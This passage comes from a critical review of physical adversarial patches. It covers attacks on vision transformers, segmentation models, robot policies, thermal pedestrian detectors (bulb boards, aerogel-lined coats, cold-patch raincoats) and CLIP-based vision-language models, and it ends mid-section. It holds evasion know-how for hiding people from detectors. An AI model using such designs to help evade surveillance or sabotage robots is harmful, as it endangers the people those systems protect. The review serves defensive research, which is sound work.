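Gu and colleagues optimised a patch to cover one square, then shifted it. In its original place, the patch fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of images. After a shift of one pixel, it fooled the model on less than 0.3%. After a shift of 16 pixels, which puts the patch exactly on the next square, it fooled the model on about 8%. For the smaller DeiT-tiny, the rate fell from 63.3% to about 2% after a one-pixel shift and to almost 30% after a 16-pixel shift.

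The reason lies in how the model turns a square's pixel values $x$ into a token $z$, using its learned matrix $E$ and a vector $u$ for the position:

$$z = Ex + u$$

If the patch moves by a whole square, $x$ stays the same and only $u$ changes. If it moves by one pixel, every weight in $E$ multiplies the pixel next to the one it multiplied before, and one edge of the patch crosses into the next square. These patches tend to look like static, in which neighbouring pixels have little in common, so the new token is very different from the one the attacker designed.

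The patches made for ResNet50 were just as fragile, though this fragility is often described as peculiar to transformers. They fooled ResNet50 on less than 0.5% of images after any shift, whether by one pixel or by 16. Transformers differ in that a patch partly survives a shift by a whole square.

The patches are fragile largely because each was optimised for one image and one position. A patch that isn't aligned with the model's grid of squares can still work if the attacker optimises it in that position. When Gu and colleagues optimised patches at random positions, where they could overlap several squares, the patches still fooled DeiT-small on 47.9% of images.

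The same patches rarely worked on other images or models. A patch made for one image fooled DeiT-small on 2.1% of other images, and a patch covering a quarter of the picture did so on only 13.4%. In transfers among two DeiT models and two ResNets, single-square patches fooled models they were not made for on at most 2.2% of images.

### G-Patch

Shao (2023), in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, aimed to make one patch that works anywhere in the picture. The attack, called G-Patch, trains a generator, a small network of five convolutional layers, to turn random noise into a patch instead of adjusting the patch's pixels directly. The software pastes the patch at a random position on a training image and feeds the result to the victim model. It then adjusts the generator to raise the probability that the victim model assigns to a label chosen in advance.

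G-Patch adapts the design of generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to fool a second network, the discriminator, which also learns. G-Patch puts the victim model in the discriminator's place and keeps it fixed, so this is still a white-box attack.

The random positions force the generator to find a pattern that works at many offsets from the grid. A larger patch makes this easier. With squares of 16 pixels, a patch $s$ pixels wide always covers at least

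$$\left\lfloor \frac{s-15}{16} \right\rfloor^2$$

complete squares, where the brackets mean rounding down. A 16-pixel patch may cover none, while an 80-pixel patch always covers at least 16. The attack success rates below are shares of the images that the victim originally labelled correctly.

| Patch width | Share of image | Complete squares always covered | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
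| 48 pixels | 4.6% | 4 | 6.7% | 2.7% | 59.5% |
| 64 pixels | 8.2% | 9 | 69.6% | 64.3% | 96.8% |
| 80 pixels | 12.8% | 16 | 97.1% | 88.7% | 99.6% |

The paper counts a success only when the model gives the chosen label, which is stricter than counting every error. The paper has no control patch of the same size, but this is less serious under the stricter measure because a plain square would rarely produce one particular label out of 1,000. The abstract's claim of over 90% success with a patch covering about 10% of the image is a little generous, because the patch that achieved it covered 12.8%.

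Swin was the easiest model to fool here, although Gu and colleagues had found it as robust as the CNNs. Both results may hold, because Swin's local windows limit the effect of a 16-pixel patch, but an 80-pixel patch can fill whole windows. The training also differed, since Shao used published models and Gu's group trained its own.

Changing the patch's colours barely affected its success rate. On ViT-B/16, a patch with a restricted brightness range succeeded on 91.6% of images in its original colours and on about 91% after two colour shifts. With half the brightness range, the patch kept over 80% of its original success rate. This is promising for an attacker using an ordinary printer, which never reproduces colours exactly.

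Shao printed the patches on A4 paper with a laser printer and photographed them beside objects with a phone. The photographs include indoor and outdoor light, steep angles and bent paper, and the published examples fool ViT-B/16. These examples show that a printed patch can fool a vision transformer without being aligned, but the paper gives no count of how many photographs succeeded.

It is also unclear how much the generator contributed. The original toaster sticker was already optimised at random positions by ordinary gradient steps, and Shao's paper does not compare the generator with that simpler method on the same transformers. Shao says that the patches transfer poorly between models and notes that the Swin patch looks different from the ViT patches, but gives no numbers for transfer.

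### Four transformers and simulated creases

More recently, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) claimed in *Vision Transformers* that patches do transfer from CNNs to transformers. They adapted a method for hiding people from CNN detectors, which simulates creases in cloth so that the patch still works on clothing. They targeted four ViT-B/16 models, which had the same size and design but differed in their initial training.

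They fine-tuned each model to decide whether a picture showed a person, using 25,000 crops from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Half the crops showed people. They kept the first eight of each model's twelve layers fixed, so much of the original training remained.

The patch's loss combined the probability of "person", a smoothness term and a term that kept the patch similar to an ordinary image. At each step, the software rotated, resized and distorted the patch, and added one crease by shifting its pixels smoothly along a random line. In the tests, the patches appeared at random positions and covered 30–60% of the picture.

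| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with patch | Attack success rate | Optimisation steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, trained on ImageNet-21k | 99.40% | 59.60% | 40.04% | 3,024 |
| DINOv3 | 94.20% | 32.80% | 65.17% | 5,328 |
| ViT, trained on ImageNet-1k | 99.40% | 33.40% | 66.40% | 4,015 |
| DINO | 95.80% | 0.02% | 99.97% | 3,039 |

Cools and colleagues almost certainly optimised each patch on the same model they tested it on. Their loss is the transformer's own "person" probability, and their results list a separate number of optimisation steps for each "target model". This is a white-box result. It shows that the method for making patches transfers from CNNs to transformers, but it is no evidence that a patch made on a CNN would fool a transformer. The paper nevertheless concludes that the patches themselves transfer, and its introduction describes making them on YOLOv5, a CNN detector,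 and then moving them to the transformers.

In the paper's only real test on another model, a patch made for the ImageNet-21k model lowered the other Google model's confidence from 99.35% to 30.28% on a single picture. Both models are transformers with the same design, and the paper says only that the example "hints" at transfer.

The size of the patches makes even the white-box rates hard to interpret. The pictures were cropped closely around the person, so a square covering up to 60% of one could hide most of the body. The paper did not test random patches as a baseline, and it leaves that to future work, along with the effects of patch size and position. DINO's fall to 0.02% is too extreme to come from covering the body alone, but covering might explain much of the 40.04% result.

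The figures for DINOv3 also conflict. Its clean accuracy is 94.20% in the table of attacks but 81.00% in the table of fine-tuning results. The real gap may be larger, because the attack table seems to count only pictures of people. DINO's accuracy falls to 0.02% in that table, and if pictures without people were included, a model that never reported a person would still be right about those. In the fine-tuning table, DINOv3 detects 68.58% of people. Each published success rate is the fall in accuracy divided by the clean accuracy, so a clean accuracy of 68.58% would reduce DINOv3's rate from 65.17% to about 52%, assuming the same accuracy under attack.

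Cools and colleagues suggest that training on more data made the ImageNet-21k model more robust. That's plausible, but they tested only one such model, and its patch was optimised for about 1,000 fewer steps than the patch for the ImageNet-1k version. They didn't print any patches, so the effect of creases in real cloth remains untested.

### Seven patches on seven models

In *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025) optimised one patch on each of seven segmentation models and tested every patch on all seven. Six of the models are CNNs, including three sizes of PIDNet, and the seventh, Segformer, is a transformer.

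The patches were 200 by 200 pixels, placed in the centre of street scenes of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels, and covered 1.9% of each image. The optimisation used 2,975 images from the Cityscapes dataset, and the tests used other images. The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which measures the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class, such as road or sky, averaged over all classes. The baseline was a patch of random noise.

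| Patch optimised on | That model's mIoU with random patch | With optimised patch | Largest loss on any other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-L | 89.96% | 79.14% | 0.19 points |
| PIDNet-M | 86.19% | 73.16% | 0.23 points |
| PIDNet-S | 86.52% | 77.91% | 0.13 points |
| ICNet | 65.55% | 62.04% | 0.09 points |
| BiSeNetV1 | 71.10% | 65.05% | 0.21 points |
| BiSeNetV2 | 68.44% | 29.91% | 0.07 points |
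| Segformer | 81.18% | 44.91% | 0.17 points |

Each patch worked on the model it was made for and had almost no effect on any other. Some of the other models scored slightly higher with these patches than with the random patch. Patches also failed to transfer between the three PIDNets, so the failure wasn't limited to pairs of a CNN and a transformer.

The patches did transfer to new images, and to pictures twice as wide as the training crops, but they were always in the same position. The software resized and flipped the street scenes before pasting in the patch unchanged, so no patch was ever moved, tilted or photographed. Shekhar and colleagues also attacked one model at a time, with nothing in the loss to encourage transfer. Their result is good evidence that patches don't automatically transfer between models, but weaker evidence about whether an attacker who aims for transfer could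 achieve it.

In the example images, the CNNs' wrong labels clustered around the patch, such as an area of "sidewalk" in the middle of the road, while Segformer mislabeled sky and vegetation far from the patch as "building". This fits the way attention lets one token affect all the others, though the paper includes no measurement of how far the errors spread.

### What models have in common

Related work on faint perturbations suggests why CNNs and transformers might fail differently. In *Enabling Heterogeneous Adversarial Transferability via Feature Permutation Attacks*, Wu and Luo (2025) used a standard method to make perturbations on ResNet-50. These fooled DenseNet121, another CNN, on 58.62% of images, but ViT-B on only 6.82%. When they swapped neighbouring values inside ResNet-50 during the optimisation, success on ViT-B rose to 27.95%. Wu and Luo believe the swaps make the CNN draw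 on wider areas of the image, as a transformer does. The attacker's choice of optimisation therefore affects transfer, although the percentages do not apply to patches because these perturbations cover the whole image.

Transfer between pedestrian detectors also depends on which model the patch was made on. *AdvSerial* (2026) reports that a patch made on YOLOv5 succeeded 87.05% of the time on YOLOv2, a close relative. Patches made on YOLO models succeeded between 16.19% and 61.90% of the time on Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, while patches made on Deformable DETR succeeded about 74% of the time on the YOLO models. DETR-type detectors usually contain a CNN too, so a patch that fools one may already disrupt a CNN's features.

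The lowest rates, from 3.81% to 29.90%, were for YOLO patches on Faster R-CNN. Both are CNN detectors, so classifying models only as CNNs or transformers misses differences that affect transfer. *AdvSerial* attributes the drop to differences in how the detectors learn and produce boxes. However, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* reports that an attack designed for transfer succeeded in both directions between YOLO models and Faster R-CNN.

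Many vision-language models reuse an image encoder from CLIP, a system trained to match pictures with captions, or from one of its successors. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, report that patches not optimised for the target model transferred between driving models at rates of 73–91%. Transfer was stronger, in both directions, between models with CLIP-based encoders. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that its patch for infrared images remained effective across several CLIP-type encoders of different sizes and with different training data.

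Two models that share an image encoder may differ mainly in the language model attached to it. A patch that corrupts the encoder's output then corrupts the input to both language models. This is a serious practical risk because developers reuse encoders so widely, but it is a weaker kind of transfer than fooling a model with an unrelated encoder.

### Robots

In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, which tests attacks on policies (models that control robots), a patch optimised on OpenVLA lowered the task success of a model derived from OpenVLA from 98.25% to 5.75%. The same method lowered success only from 92% to 86% on π0, which has a different design and training.

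These tests ran in simulation. The paper's "physical" results also come from the simulator, using patches optimised on real-world recordings. The trial on an actual robot covered three tasks with three repetitions, too few to estimate a failure rate, and every run failed with the patch present.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, achieved much stronger transfer. They optimised a patch on FastWAM, a world action model, which is a type of policy that learns to predict how a scene will change as well as how to act. The optimisation maximises the difference the patch makes to the model's internal state just before the model produces movements. It doesn't target a particular wrong movement, so one patch can work on many tasks.

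The patch was a 25-centimetre square lying under an object the robot had to handle. Liu and colleagues then used it unchanged on four other policies, and tested an unoptimised random patch in the same places. Each number in the table below is an average over 400 simulated attempts, and the last column shows the net attack success.

| Policy | Task success, no patch | Random patch | Optimised patch | Net attack success |
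|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (optimised on) | 95.50% | 62.25% | 35.25% | 27.00 points |
| LaWAM | 99.00% | 92.25% | 41.75% | 50.50 points |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.50% | 86.00% | 41.25% | 44.75 points |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.50% | 49.25% | 38.25 points |
| π0 | 93.00% | 76.25% | 24.25% | 52.00 points |

The net effect was larger on every other policy than on FastWAM, partly because the random patch already disrupted FastWAM so badly that the pattern had less to add. The patch's total effect on FastWAM was about 60 points, but the random-patch control showed that more than half of that came from putting any square of noise under the object.

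The patch was much less effective when it lay elsewhere on the table, where FastWAM's success rate recovered to between 76.00% and 85.25% and π0's to between 50.00% and 77.00%. But an attacker could move it from one relevant object to another without optimising it again. In tasks with two objects, a patch under the second one left only 10 successes in 300 attempts. In 87% of the failures, the robot had already completed its work with the first object, so the patch mainly disrupted work with the object it lay beneath. That part of the study had no random-patch control.

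Liu and colleagues also report that printed patches disrupted a real robot, but they give the figures only in a supplement. All five policies performed the same family of simulated tasks, and part of their shared weakness may come from similar training data.

### What would count as transfer between architectures

A convincing test would fix the patch before trying it on the target model. The attacker could use the source model's gradients, but not the target's gradients or outputs, even to choose among finished patches. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), another attack on robot policies, allows its attacker to query the victim while optimising. It uses "transfer" to mean transfer across scenes and tasks, which is legitimate but isn't evidence of transfer to an unseen model.

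The target model would also need a different architecture and an independently trained encoder. If a patch made on one CLIP-based model works on another, it should also be tested on a model without a CLIP encoder. A claim about transfer between CNNs and transformers requires tests on at least one of each, in both directions, because the results for pedestrian detectors differ so much by direction.

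Each model should then be tested on the optimised patch and a size-matched control in the same positions, including positions off the token grid. The net attack success on the source can then be compared with that on the target. Shekhar and colleagues made the right comparison for CNNs and a transformer and found almost no transfer, but they kept the patch in one place. Liu and colleagues found strong transfer with a proper control, but included no purely convolutional policy.

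To support a claim that a patch works physically, the tester would have to print it and count the target model's failures. A single photograph can show that a patch sometimes works on another model, but distinguishing reliable transfer from chance takes a few hundred, with the control photographed under the same conditions.

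## Patches made of heat for thermal cameras

Colour patches work because a camera records the light that printed ink reflects. A thermal camera records heat radiation instead, so an attacker has to build the pattern from warm and cool areas. The attacker therefore has far fewer things to optimise, and a pattern drawn on a thermal image may be impossible to make.

### What a thermal camera records

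A thermal camera records radiation with wavelengths about twenty times longer than those of visible light. It needs no lamp or daylight, so it is useful for security and driving at night. Its images are greyscale, and in the studies below warm surfaces look bright and cool ones dark.

How strongly a surface radiates depends on its temperature and its emissivity. Emissivity is a number from 0 to 1 that compares the surface with a perfect radiator at the same temperature. An opaque surface also reflects some of the radiation arriving from its surroundings. Over all wavelengths, the total leaving the surface is

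$$M=\varepsilon\sigma T^4+(1-\varepsilon)\sigma T_{\text{env}}^4$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the emissivity, $T$ the surface temperature in kelvin, $T_{\text{env}}$ the temperature of the surroundings and $\sigma$ a physical constant.

Suppose a printed sheet is at 33 °C in a room at 20 °C, and two of its inks have emissivities of 0.95 and 0.93. A camera that treats every surface as a perfect radiator would measure them at 32.4 °C and 32.1 °C, so a black ink and a white one can look almost the same. Aluminium foil at 33 °C has an emissivity of 0.05 and would measure 20.7 °C, because it mostly reflects the room. An attacker can therefore make part of a person look darker in a thermal image by cooling it, insulating it or covering it with metal, but not by printing on it.

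### Bulbs, pastes and insulation

In *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021) first tried the usual method of optimising every pixel of a grey square, using YOLOv3, a CNN detector they had retrained on thermal street images, as the target. Average precision fell by 74.57%, but the square looked like static, which would have been very hard to reproduce with heat sources.

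They then started from a part they could buy. A small bulb appears in a thermal image as a spot that fades outwards along a bell curve, so a board with $M$ bulbs looks like

$$P(x,y)=\mu+\sum_{i=1}^{M}s\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-a_i)^2+(y-b_i)^2}{2w^2}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the grey level of the board, and $s$ and $w$ are the measured brightness and width of one spot. The optimiser adjusts only the centres $(a_i,b_i)$, which reduces the number of variables by a factor of about a thousand.

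In edited images, a pattern of 22 spots lowered average precision by 64.12%, compared with 29.69% for a blank square and 25.05% for random noise. The researchers also built a 35-centimetre cardboard version with bulbs for less than five dollars and filmed people carrying it 3 to 15 metres from the camera. Average precision fell by 34.48% with the bulbs and by 14.91% with a blank board, so holding up a board could account for over two fifths of the effect. Guesmi and colleagues call this the first attempt to attack thermal person detectors in the real world.

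Later designs did not need batteries. *Infrared Invisible Clothing* (2022) used aerogel, a light insulating material, to make clothing with a pattern like a QR code that hid the wearer from several angles. In *HOTCOLD Block* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues attached warming and cooling pastes to the body in blocks without fine texture. An optimiser chose the size, shape and position of the blocks. They reported successful attacks in both edited images and physical tests.

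In *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, Wei, Yu and Huang (2023) optimised the shape of an insulating patch and its position on the target. An extra loss term encouraged the covered areas to stay together so that someone could cut the patch out. Making a patch took half an hour.

Success rates from this period should be read with caution. Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, reproduced the insulating patch and found that its success depended heavily on the detector's confidence threshold. They report that lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.4 can reduce the success of such attacks from over 90% to below 20%. Many of these patches had lowered the detector's confidence only slightly, so it still detected the person at the lower threshold.

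### A coat designed on a thermal 3D model

The group behind the bulbs and the QR-code clothing returned to insulation in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Their earlier garment had taken seven people 15 days to make and looked strange because the aerogel was on the outside. This time they fixed 36 aerogel squares, each 6 centimetres wide, inside an ordinary sunscreen coat. Less body heat reaches the fabric over each square, so dark squares appear in the thermal image while the coat looks normal to the eye.

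The researchers designed the layout on a three-dimensional model of a person in a coat. They covered the model with real thermal photographs, because a colour model converted to grey lacks the temperature differences of real clothing. They photographed the clothing by day and by night, indoors and outdoors, and switched between these four surfaces at random during optimisation. The software viewed the model from all sides and pasted it into thermal street scenes. It then adjusted the position $(x_i,y_i)$ and angle $\alpha_i$ of each square to minimise

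$$L=L_{\text{det}}+0.1\,L_{\text{dist}}$$

$L_{\text{det}}$ is the highest objectness score among the boxes that overlap the person enough. $L_{\text{dist}}$ falls as the squares move apart, up to a limit, which discourages overlaps that would be impossible to sew.

In the physical test, volunteers turned on the spot 3, 5 or 7 metres from the camera. The researchers filmed 100 videos and took 6,000 images from them, 2,000 for each of the three kinds of clothing. The target was YOLOv9, a recent CNN detector, with a confidence threshold of 0.7. The rates below are shares of all the people present, including any the detector would have missed anyway.

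| Clothing | Edited images | Real coat, indoors | Real coat, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.65% | 7.12% | 8.38% |
| 36 squares placed at random | 38.19% | 26.53% | 23.03% |
| 36 squares in the optimised layout | 86.38% | 80.11% | 76.85% |

The random layout is a good size-matched control because it uses the same number of squares on the same kind of coat. This is the best-controlled physical result for a thermal patch covered here, with net attack success of about 54 percentage points both indoors and outdoors. However, the threshold favours the attacker, and Zhu and colleagues report that success falls at lower thresholds, although the optimised layout still clearly outperformed the random one.

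More insulation did not always help. In the simulation, raising the number of squares from 36 to 60 lowered success from 86.38% to 83.73%, and widening them from 6 to 12 centimetres lowered it to 78.12%. The group had earlier found that fully insulated clothing had only a weak effect. Such clothing leaves the person's outline intact, while scattered cold squares break it up.

The coat kept working in fog (74.58% success) and after five hours of wear (77.83%). When standing volunteers crossed their arms over the pattern, success fell from 81.06% to 60.79%. A more basic problem is that the pattern fades from the thermal image in weather above about 30 °C, when the squares are nearly as warm as the body.

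Transfer to other detectors was weak at first. In edited images, the layout made for YOLOv9 succeeded 50–58% of the time on three other YOLO models and 26–31% on four transformer-based detectors. The random layout succeeded 38.19% of the time on YOLOv9, but the paper doesn't report its success rate on the other models, so the results on transformers may come entirely from wearing cold squares rather than from how they were arranged.

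Optimising one layout against YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR together raised the attack's success rate on all nine unseen detectors to between 70.35% and 81.03%. A real coat with this layout hid its wearer from the transformer DINO 57.29% of the time and from YOLOv8 68.33% of the time. These results are much better evidence that the attack transfers between models, although most of the test detectors were closely related to one of the three used for optimisation.

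### One cold pattern for many people

Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal Topology Collapse*, attacked similar detectors without using their gradients. Their method, UPPA, places a 6 by 6 grid of possible cold blocks on the person. The optimiser switches each block on or off and bends its edges. Each edge is a curve

$$B(t)=(1-t)^2P_0+2t(1-t)P_1+t^2P_2,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

between two corners of the grid, $P_0$ and $P_2$. The point $P_1$ starts halfway between them and can move only at right angles to the edge, by at most 0.45 of the grid spacing. This keeps neighbouring edges from crossing, so the blocks remain shapes that someone can make.

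The search starts with 50 candidate patterns and improves them over ten rounds. In each round, every candidate moves towards its own best version so far and the best version of any candidate. The attacker needs only the detector's confidence scores, which are averaged over the whole dataset and over random changes that imitate wrinkled cloth, movement and camera noise.

The bulb positions on the bulb board were optimised over many pedestrians, and different people carried the same board. Hu and colleagues nevertheless list it among attacks fitted to a single case, and call UPPA the first universal physical attack on infrared pedestrian detectors. UPPA adds a universal pattern that is found without gradients and made from cold patches, which need no power supply.

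In edited images, an attack succeeds when the detector's confidence in a person it had originally found drops below 0.5. With a separate pattern for each of nine detectors, the success rate on one thermal dataset ranged from 20.20% for the transformer DETR to 89.91% for Faster R-CNN. UPPA averaged 55.40% on YOLOv3 across five datasets, about ten percentage points more than the strongest of three earlier methods. Those methods were designed to fit a new pattern to each image, so using them to make one shared pattern put them at a disadvantage.

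The YOLOv3 pattern also worked on datasets it was not made for. Its success rate was 62.42% on the original dataset and between 34.27% and 77.01% on four others. The paper's average "transfer" rate of 51.75% includes the original dataset. Without that dataset, the average is 49.1%.

The same pattern succeeded 35–63% of the time on six other CNN detectors, but only 26.25% on Deformable DETR and 14.30% on DETR. Patterns made for these two transformers also had low success rates, at 23.24% and 20.20%, so the transformers' resistance to this kind of pattern may explain the low rates more than poor transfer does.

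The rates Hu and colleagues report for transfer between models may be too high. Patterns made on DETR had a success rate of 20.20% on DETR itself, which equals 20 out of 99 images. On three CNNs they scored exactly 80%, 85% and 90%, as they would in a test on 20 images. This suggests that the transfer tests counted only images on which the pattern had already fooled the model it was made for.

For the physical test, the researchers put cold patches at about 24 °C inside a transparent raincoat and took 232 images. YOLOv3 missed the wearer in every counted image taken from 4.8 to 6.0 metres away, and in 85.29% of those at 8.4 metres. The overall miss rate was 92.59%.

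That is far above the 62.42% in edited images, but the paper reports no physical test of a blank or random pattern, or of the raincoat alone, and the coat itself may have changed how the body looked to the camera. The blocks' coldness made surprisingly little difference in the edited images, where the darkest succeeded 62.42% of the time and the brightest 51.59%, so much of the effect may come from covering the body with any large pattern.

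Retraining the detector worked much better against UPPA than against the aerogel coat. On a dataset where UPPA had succeeded 86.21% of the time, retraining YOLOv3 on attacked images reduced the attack success rate to 28.16%, and an attacker who optimised a new pattern against the retrained model reached only 36.89%. Filling in the patch in the image left the success rate at 66.09%. For the coat, retraining reduced the success rate only from 86.38% to 75.10%.

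The amount of retraining may explain part of the difference. Zhu and colleagues used one attacked image for every nine clean ones, because a larger share lowered average precision on clean images by more than ten points. Hu and colleagues report a mix of five to one but no accuracy on clean images afterwards, so the effect of their stronger defence on clean accuracy is unknown.

### How distance and threshold change the result

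Yong and colleagues also made a patch of their own. They cut a single shape from foil-faced insulation and described its outline by a Fourier series:

$$F(t)=\sum_{k=-K}^{K}c_k e^{ikt},\qquad 0\le t\le 2\pi$$

As $t$ increases, $F(t)$ traces a closed curve. $c_0$ sets its centre, $c_1$ and $c_{-1}$ make it an ellipse, and the remaining terms add bumps and hollows. With $K=6$, 13 complex numbers define the shape. A formula turns the outline into a filled area, so the optimiser can follow the gradient from the detector's score back to these numbers.

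In edited images, the shape covered about 12% of the person's bounding box and pushed confidence below 0.1 in the published examples. Average precision on YOLOv3 fell only from 100% to 91.04%, because the patch mostly lowered the confidence of correct boxes without ranking wrong boxes above them.

In the physical test, a person wearing the patch walked towards the camera. The table gives the share of cases in which YOLOv3's confidence stayed below each threshold.

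| Distance | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–45 m | 10% | 92% | 100% |
| 25–35 m | 11% | 60% | 88% |
| 15–25 m | 4% | 16% | 31% |

At a threshold of 0.1, the detector still found the wearer about nine times out of ten. Whether this patch works at 40 metres therefore depends almost entirely on the threshold, which the camera's operator can change, though lowering it also causes more false alarms.

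This patch worked better from farther away, whereas the aerogel coat stayed above 78% from 3 to 8 metres and then weakened quickly. This is probably because small squares blur together at a distance, while one large shape remains visible even when the camera can no longer pick out the head and legs. Distant people are also harder to detect with or without a patch. In the photographed trials, YOLOv3 consistently found a companion without a patch, but the paper gives no failure rate for an unoptimised shape at each distance.

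### Thermal images that a model describes in words

More recent attacks target vision-language models that label thermal images, caption them or answer questions about them. These models can detect a person but mislabel them, for example as a giraffe.

*Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* attacks them with a patch called UCGP, made of thin, dark, curved lines on a 5 by 5 grid. The patch is a quarter as wide as the person is tall. The attacker needs the image encoder's output, a list of numbers $z$ for each image, but not its weights or gradients. The method first collects these outputs for clean images of people and finds their mean $\mu$ and the main directions $U$ in which they vary. It then searches for a patch that increases

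$$r=\left\|(I-UU^\top)(z'-\mu)\right\|^2$$

where $z'$ is the output with the patch present and $I$ is the identity matrix. Movement along $U$ resembles an ordinary change of pose or distance, so the formula counts only movement in other directions. Another term disturbs which images the encoder treats as similar. Neither term names a wrong label, so one patch can affect labels, captions and answers.

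*InfraQR* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker more freedom by using the encoder's gradients to fit a new patch to every image. Each patch was a 21 by 21 grid resembling a QR code. It covered 2.7% of the picture and sat at the edge, away from the main object. To choose the position, the researchers tried a grey square at 16 places and kept the place where it most weakened the correct label.

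Both studies tested four CLIP-type encoders. The UCGP columns give the share of 300 images of people that received another label. The InfraQR columns give accuracy on 300 images from 30 categories.

| Encoder | UCGP, optimised | UCGP, random layout | InfraQR, clean accuracy | InfraQR, accuracy with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 94.33% | 5.33% | 98.67% | 0.70% |
| OpenCLIP | 61.67% | 3.67% | 96.00% | 3.64% |
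| Meta-CLIP | 34.33% | 2.00% | 96.67% | 10.81% |
| EVA-CLIP | 48.00% | 4.00% | 98.33% | 62.40% |

The random layout shows that covering part of the person explains little of UCGP's effect. Replacing the curved lines with straight ones reduced success on OpenAI CLIP from 94.33% to 7.00%, although an earlier grid-shaped attack adapted to the same test reached 19.33%. Such a large benefit from curving the lines is harder to believe than the random-layout result and needs replication.

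The UCGP rates in the table come from a patch optimised for each encoder, so they don't measure transfer between encoders. The patch made on OpenAI CLIP succeeded less often on the other three, at 51.15% on Meta-CLIP, 14.53% on OpenCLIP and 13.95% on EVA-CLIP. It transferred much better to new data. Although the 300 test images were colour photographs converted by software to look thermal, the same patch fooled OpenAI CLIP on at least 93.36% of images from each of four other thermal datasets.

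UCGP also affected models that produce text. Another language model, GPT-5, judged their output. Caption accuracy scores fell by 15 to 20 points out of 100, and the share of correct answers fell by 16 to 23 percentage points.

Of the attacks on vision-language models discussed here, only UCGP has a reported physical test. The researchers attached cold patches to an inner garment, covered them with another layer and filmed the wearer. The wearer was mislabelled in 70.76% of frames indoors, at 6.2 to 11.0 metres, and in 73.96% outdoors, at 7.8 to 12.6 metres. These rates cover labelling only, and the paper reports no physical test with a random patch layout.

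Retraining the model on images with the patch lowered the attack's success rate in edited images from 94.33% to 15.33%, but a new patch optimised against the retrained model raised it to 78.00%. A defender who tests only the old patch would greatly overestimate the protection.

InfraQR's effect on text was less consistent. Li and colleagues tested the edited images on models they had not used in the optimisation. Accuracy on questions fell by 11 to 17 percentage points, compared with 3 to 10 for the strongest of three earlier patches on each model. For this test, the attacker had to know the question and the correct answer in advance.

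The caption results are weaker evidence because the similarity score may partly measure how a caption changes when any odd square appears in the picture. On LLaVA-1.6, InfraQR lowered the similarity to the original caption by 33.03 points, but an earlier patch lowered it by 29.73 points even though it had cut the CLIP encoder's accuracy by only 1.69 points.

*AirflowAttack* (2026) changes the whole image with a pattern like turbulent warm air, so it is a different kind of attack from a visible square patch. Its single pattern made models mislabel aerial and satellite thermal images 48.5% of the time on average.

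Li and colleagues tested InfraQR only by editing images, and they do not claim that it would survive manufacture, sensor noise or a change of viewpoint. Building it would require hundreds of small hot and cold cells with sharp borders, which tend to blur as heat spreads. The object would also have to stay at the edge of the frame as the camera moved, and the attacker would need a new one for every image.

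## Patches that fool visible and thermal cameras together

A printed pattern barely changes a thermal image, and insulation hidden inside a coat doesn't change a colour photograph. Many drones, cars and security systems carry both visible and thermal cameras so that they can work in the dark, and engineers often assume that two cameras are also harder to fool than one. Several research groups have tested this assumption with objects that change both images at once.

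### How detectors combine two images

In early fusion, the model receives the visible and thermal images as a single input, for example with thermal brightness as a fourth value for each pixel beside red, green and blue. In middle fusion, separate branches process the two images, and a later layer merges their features. In late fusion, each branch produces its own boxes and scores, which the system then merges. Early and middle fusion depend on the two images lining up, because the model combines data from the same position in each.

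Independent detectors merge nothing. Each camera has its own model, and the operator needs a rule for disagreements. If the alarm sounds when either model finds a person, the attacker has to hide from both. If it sounds only when both agree, hiding from one is enough. Attack papers usually assume the first rule, under which an attack succeeds when

$$\max\big(f_{\text{vis}},\, f_{\text{th}}\big) < c$$

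where $f_{\text{vis}}$ and $f_{\text{th}}$ are the two models' confidence scores for the person and $c$ is the threshold.

A patch's separate success rates against the colour and thermal models don't determine how often it fools both at once. If the colour model misses a person in 70 out of 100 frames and the thermal model misses the same person in 75 of those 100, both miss in at least 45 frames and at most 70.

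### The argument that a second sensor protects

The argument's first premise is that a pattern made for one camera is invisible to the other, so one of the two images stays clean. Its second premise is that a detector with one clean image will use it.

Patterns designed without regard to the thermal camera usually fail to fool it. In *CDUPatch*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested boards in five plain colours on vehicles. The boards hid the vehicles from a thermal detector only 4.6% to 10.9% of the time. A patch optimised without any model of heat succeeded 41.3% of the time on a colour version of the detector YOLOv5 and 20.7% on a thermal version.

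But an attacker can target both cameras with one object. Every material has both a colour and a thermal appearance, so the object can carry a pattern for each sensor and corrupt both images.

### One shape for both cameras

In *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023), Wei, Huang and colleagues used white aerogel, which looks cold to a thermal camera, so the patch's outline appears in both the visible and thermal images. They optimised only the outline and kept the material's original colour.

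A smooth curve through a ring of points defines each shape. Every point has to stay in its own sector of a circle, which keeps the outline from crossing itself, and other limits keep the shape on the body and wide enough to cut out. The attacker needs only the confidence scores of two independent detectors. The search starts with 30 shapes, recombines them for up to 200 rounds and stops when one succeeds. It measures each shape's progress against each detector as

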